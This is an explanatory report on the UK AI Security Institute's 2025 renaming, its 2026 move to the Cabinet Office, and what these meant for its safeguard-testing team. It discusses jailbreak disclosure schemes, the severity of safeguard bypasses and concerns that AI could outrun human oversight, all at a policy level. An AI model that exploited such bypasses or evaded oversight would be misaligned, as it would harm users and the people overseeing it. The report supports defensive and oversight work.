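On 12 October 2026 the job board had one Red Team vacancy, in the Alignment sub-team. By 23 November AISI had no technical vacancies.

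## What the 2025 renaming and the 2026 move to the Cabinet Office changed

Since the start of 2025, the Safeguard Analysis team's parent institute has changed its name and its department. The renaming narrowed the range of harms the institute studies but made little difference to safeguard testing, which was already a kind of security work.

### The new name and the reasons for it

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The announcement came around the Munich Security Conference, the same week the UK declined to sign an international AI pact at a summit in Paris. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, Kyle called the changes "the next logical step" in the government's approach to responsible AI and said they would help the economy grow. He also announced a partnership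 with Anthropic, which hoped public services would use its chatbot Claude. The government was therefore considering becoming a customer of a company whose safeguards AISI tests.

Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February. He said the government's plans for AI-led growth depended on reducing the risks, and the risks he named were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He promised that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security.

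The only new unit was a criminal misuse team, which would work jointly with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The journalist Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the team would look for ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In its 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute described work with the Home Office and police to map how criminals might use frontier models. It also wanted to study real criminal prompts with AI developers, and to share its results so that police could decide where to put their resources.

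Kyle told Parliament that AISI's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". DSIT said more firmly that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle pointed to other DSIT programmes on these subjects, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on reducing bias.

### Had the institute always focused on security?

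Kyle promised on 14 February that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on".

The claim about the past is wrong for the institute as a whole. In the founding paper of November 2023, DSIT planned to evaluate biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy. It gave software for finding bias in training data as an example of what the institute might build. DSIT also expected the institute's interests to expand as it grew, and wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope", so security was one of two aims from the beginning.

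A defender of Kyle could say that the founding paper was only a plan, and AISI's published tests of May 2024 did not cover bias. However, AISI had listed societal impacts among its areas of testing in February 2024. Kyle's two claims also cannot both be right. Excluding bias changed the work if AISI was still working on it when Kyle renamed the institute. If AISI had already stopped, the work may not have changed in 2025, but Kyle was still wrong to say "always".

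The comparison below sets the founding paper's plans against AISI's 2025 agenda and its later work.

| Subject | Plans in November 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | In scope | Excluded by ministers, and not one of the agenda's six risk areas |
| Effects on democracy | In scope | No area of its own, though the Societal Resilience and Human Influence teams could cover parts of it |
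| Manipulation and persuasion | In scope | Human Influence team |
| Crime | Cybercrime | Separate team for a wider range of crimes |
| Loss of control | In scope | Autonomous Systems team, then also the Red Team's Alignment and Control sub-teams |
| Misuse safeguards | In scope | Safeguard Analysis team, then the Red Team's Misuse sub-team |

Kyle's promise that the work would not change was therefore more accurate than his account of the past. But setting up a team to work on fraud and child sexual abuse did change the work, since the founding paper's evaluation priorities included neither.

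### The effect on safeguards work

Both claims are much better supported for safeguards, and the new name suited this team at least as well as any other part of the institute. DSIT had placed the subject under "System safety and security" in 2023, and by mid-2024 the team's scope included conventional security attacks. Ten days before the renaming, AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards, in which it asked developers to state which attackers a safeguard had to stop.

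National security partners did become more prominent. In its 2025 agenda, AISI listed the three bodies from Kyle's statement as partners and said it shared findings with national security officials. The change was partly one of wording, since DSIT had already argued in 2023 that only governments could run evaluations related to national security because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

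The clearest product of the closer partnership is *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post from September 2025 that AISI lists on its site. In it, Robert Kirk, then a misuse researcher at AISI, and Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, asked whether AI companies could borrow a practice from ordinary software, where someone who finds a flaw reports it to the maker, who can then fix it before criminals exploit it. In AI safeguards, the equivalent flaw is a jailbreak.

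Professional Security reported that the advice covered "bounty" programmes, which reward people for reporting bypasses, and disclosure programmes, which provide a way to report them. The advice drew partly on AISI's safeguard testing and on its experience as a judge in the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest to attack AI agents.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Kirk and his co-author welcomed new bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic. They advised companies to define a scheme's scope clearly, to find and deal with obvious weaknesses themselves before opening it, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a scheme does not by itself make a model safer.

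They left open some questions that make jailbreaks harder to handle than ordinary bugs. One was how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is used. The same jailbreak might do little harm in a chatbot that recommends films but a great deal in an agent with access to customers' bank details. Another was how companies should cooperate when an attack works on several models. If one company fixes its model and the finder then publishes the method, users of the other models are exposed.

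The team's work gained a new partner with the post, but the idea predated the renaming. DSIT had suggested in the founding paper that the institute could help set up a process for academics and the public to report vulnerabilities in AI systems.

Almost a year after the post, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix the ones they know about. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both have an interest in better treatment of outside researchers. But their complaint fits AISI's limited powers, since the institute can recommend a reporting scheme but cannot require one.

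### Critics of the renaming

Michael Birtwhistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected most directly to what AISI was giving up. His organisation works to make data and AI benefit society. In comments reported by Say, he accepted that national security and crime deserved attention, but was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of AISI's scope. He thought this could leave people exposed to harms the government had promised to tackle through AISI, and he saw no clear plan for dealing with them elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute had some stake in this, because DSIT had named it in 2023 among the organisations whose work AISI's tests of societal impacts would build on.

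AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, defended the change by saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", but this does not address Birtwhistle's point about earlier promises. Kyle's statement to Parliament partly addresses it, because he named DSIT programmes that were dealing with bias. That answer became weaker 17 months later, when the government abolished DSIT and published a fact sheet on where its functions would go that did not mention the work on bias.

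The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, was worried instead by signs of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", though it accepted that the change might be in name only. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguished safety, which means preventing harm in general, from security, which usually implies an adversary. Aviation safety, for example, deals with faulty aircraft, and airport security with attackers. Computing went further than the group and reported that AISI would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

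Computing's version was too strong even at the time. In the same statement that explained the new name, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that AISI would be critical in dealing with this. AISI's later work also suggests that "security" has not crowded out misalignment. It published a report in May 2026 on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and most of the Red Team's posts since late 2025 have been about what models do on their own.

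One reason may be that testers can treat a misaligned model as an adversary, much like a human attacker, so the subject fits under "security". Harm without an adversary fits much less well. For example, a recruitment tool can mark down women's applications without anyone attacking or misusing it, and without the tool trying to evade anyone. Ministers told AISI to leave this kind of harm to others, so Birtwhistle's criticism has held up better than the fear that AISI would stop studying dangerous models.

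None of this shows that the renaming encouraged the work on misalignment. AISI was already planning to study loss of control in 2023, and the work more likely expanded because models became more capable.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and on 22 July his government announced that it would split up DSIT. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office would take over AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Science and innovation went to a renamed business department, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department.

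The government also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy and to pursue growth and changes to public services. Despite its name, it is not a revival of the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce.

The government gave little explanation for moving AISI in particular. It mentioned the institute in a single sentence, alongside AI strategy and adoption, right after saying it urgently wanted more AI in the civil service. AISI now shares a department with officials whose job is to get government using AI. That could create pressure to play down bad test results, but the same risk existed in DSIT, and there is no sign that it has happened.

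Being closer to the prime minister did not protect AISI's access to models. By 25 September Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model for testing, as Kelly reported during the dispute over the White House's request. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) also had trouble reaching the institute, and complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed until that week. The reorganisation may have contributed to the delay, but it's hard to tell from the dates alone.

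### New leaders and their letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's leadership also changed in 2026. Before the move, its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. By late November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

Leung left both her full-time jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, so the two bodies share a senior figure. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

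De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), four pages long and dated 29 November, sets out the directors' view of the risks. Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee the next day. In one, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. In the other, they wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

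The directors were more cautious in these passages than some of the coverage suggested. A Reuters report in the Straits Times attributed to the letter the view that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne published, those words are Burnham's own comment, made just after he read a sentence from the letter in which the directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

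The letter's warning about the "significant limitations" of current safety techniques comes closest to the team's subject. "Safety techniques" could include refusal training and misuse monitors, but the passages Burnham read out were about overseeing and controlling AI, which is closer to the work of the Control and Alignment sub-teams. Burnham came closer to misuse when he told the committee that developers should concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors", a restriction AISI would call an access safeguard.

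### No visible change for the team

No public document shows that the move to the Cabinet Office changed what the team does. The best evidence that the work stayed the same is AISI's September 2026 advert for the Misuse sub-team, which offered the same sample projects as AISI had offered almost a year earlier, when it was under DSIT. Staff may have received new instructions privately, but nothing published since July suggests that they did.

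AISI's stated mission did not change with the move either. In 2023 DSIT gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute now describes its mission on GOV.UK as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, but it had used almost the same words in the 2025 research agenda, more than a year before it changed department.

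At the start of December 2026, AISI's GOV.UK page described it as "part of the Cabinet Office", but the footer beneath the directors' letter on its own website still placed it in DSIT and carried the abolished department's logo. The GOV.UK page is correct, and the footer is probably an oversight.
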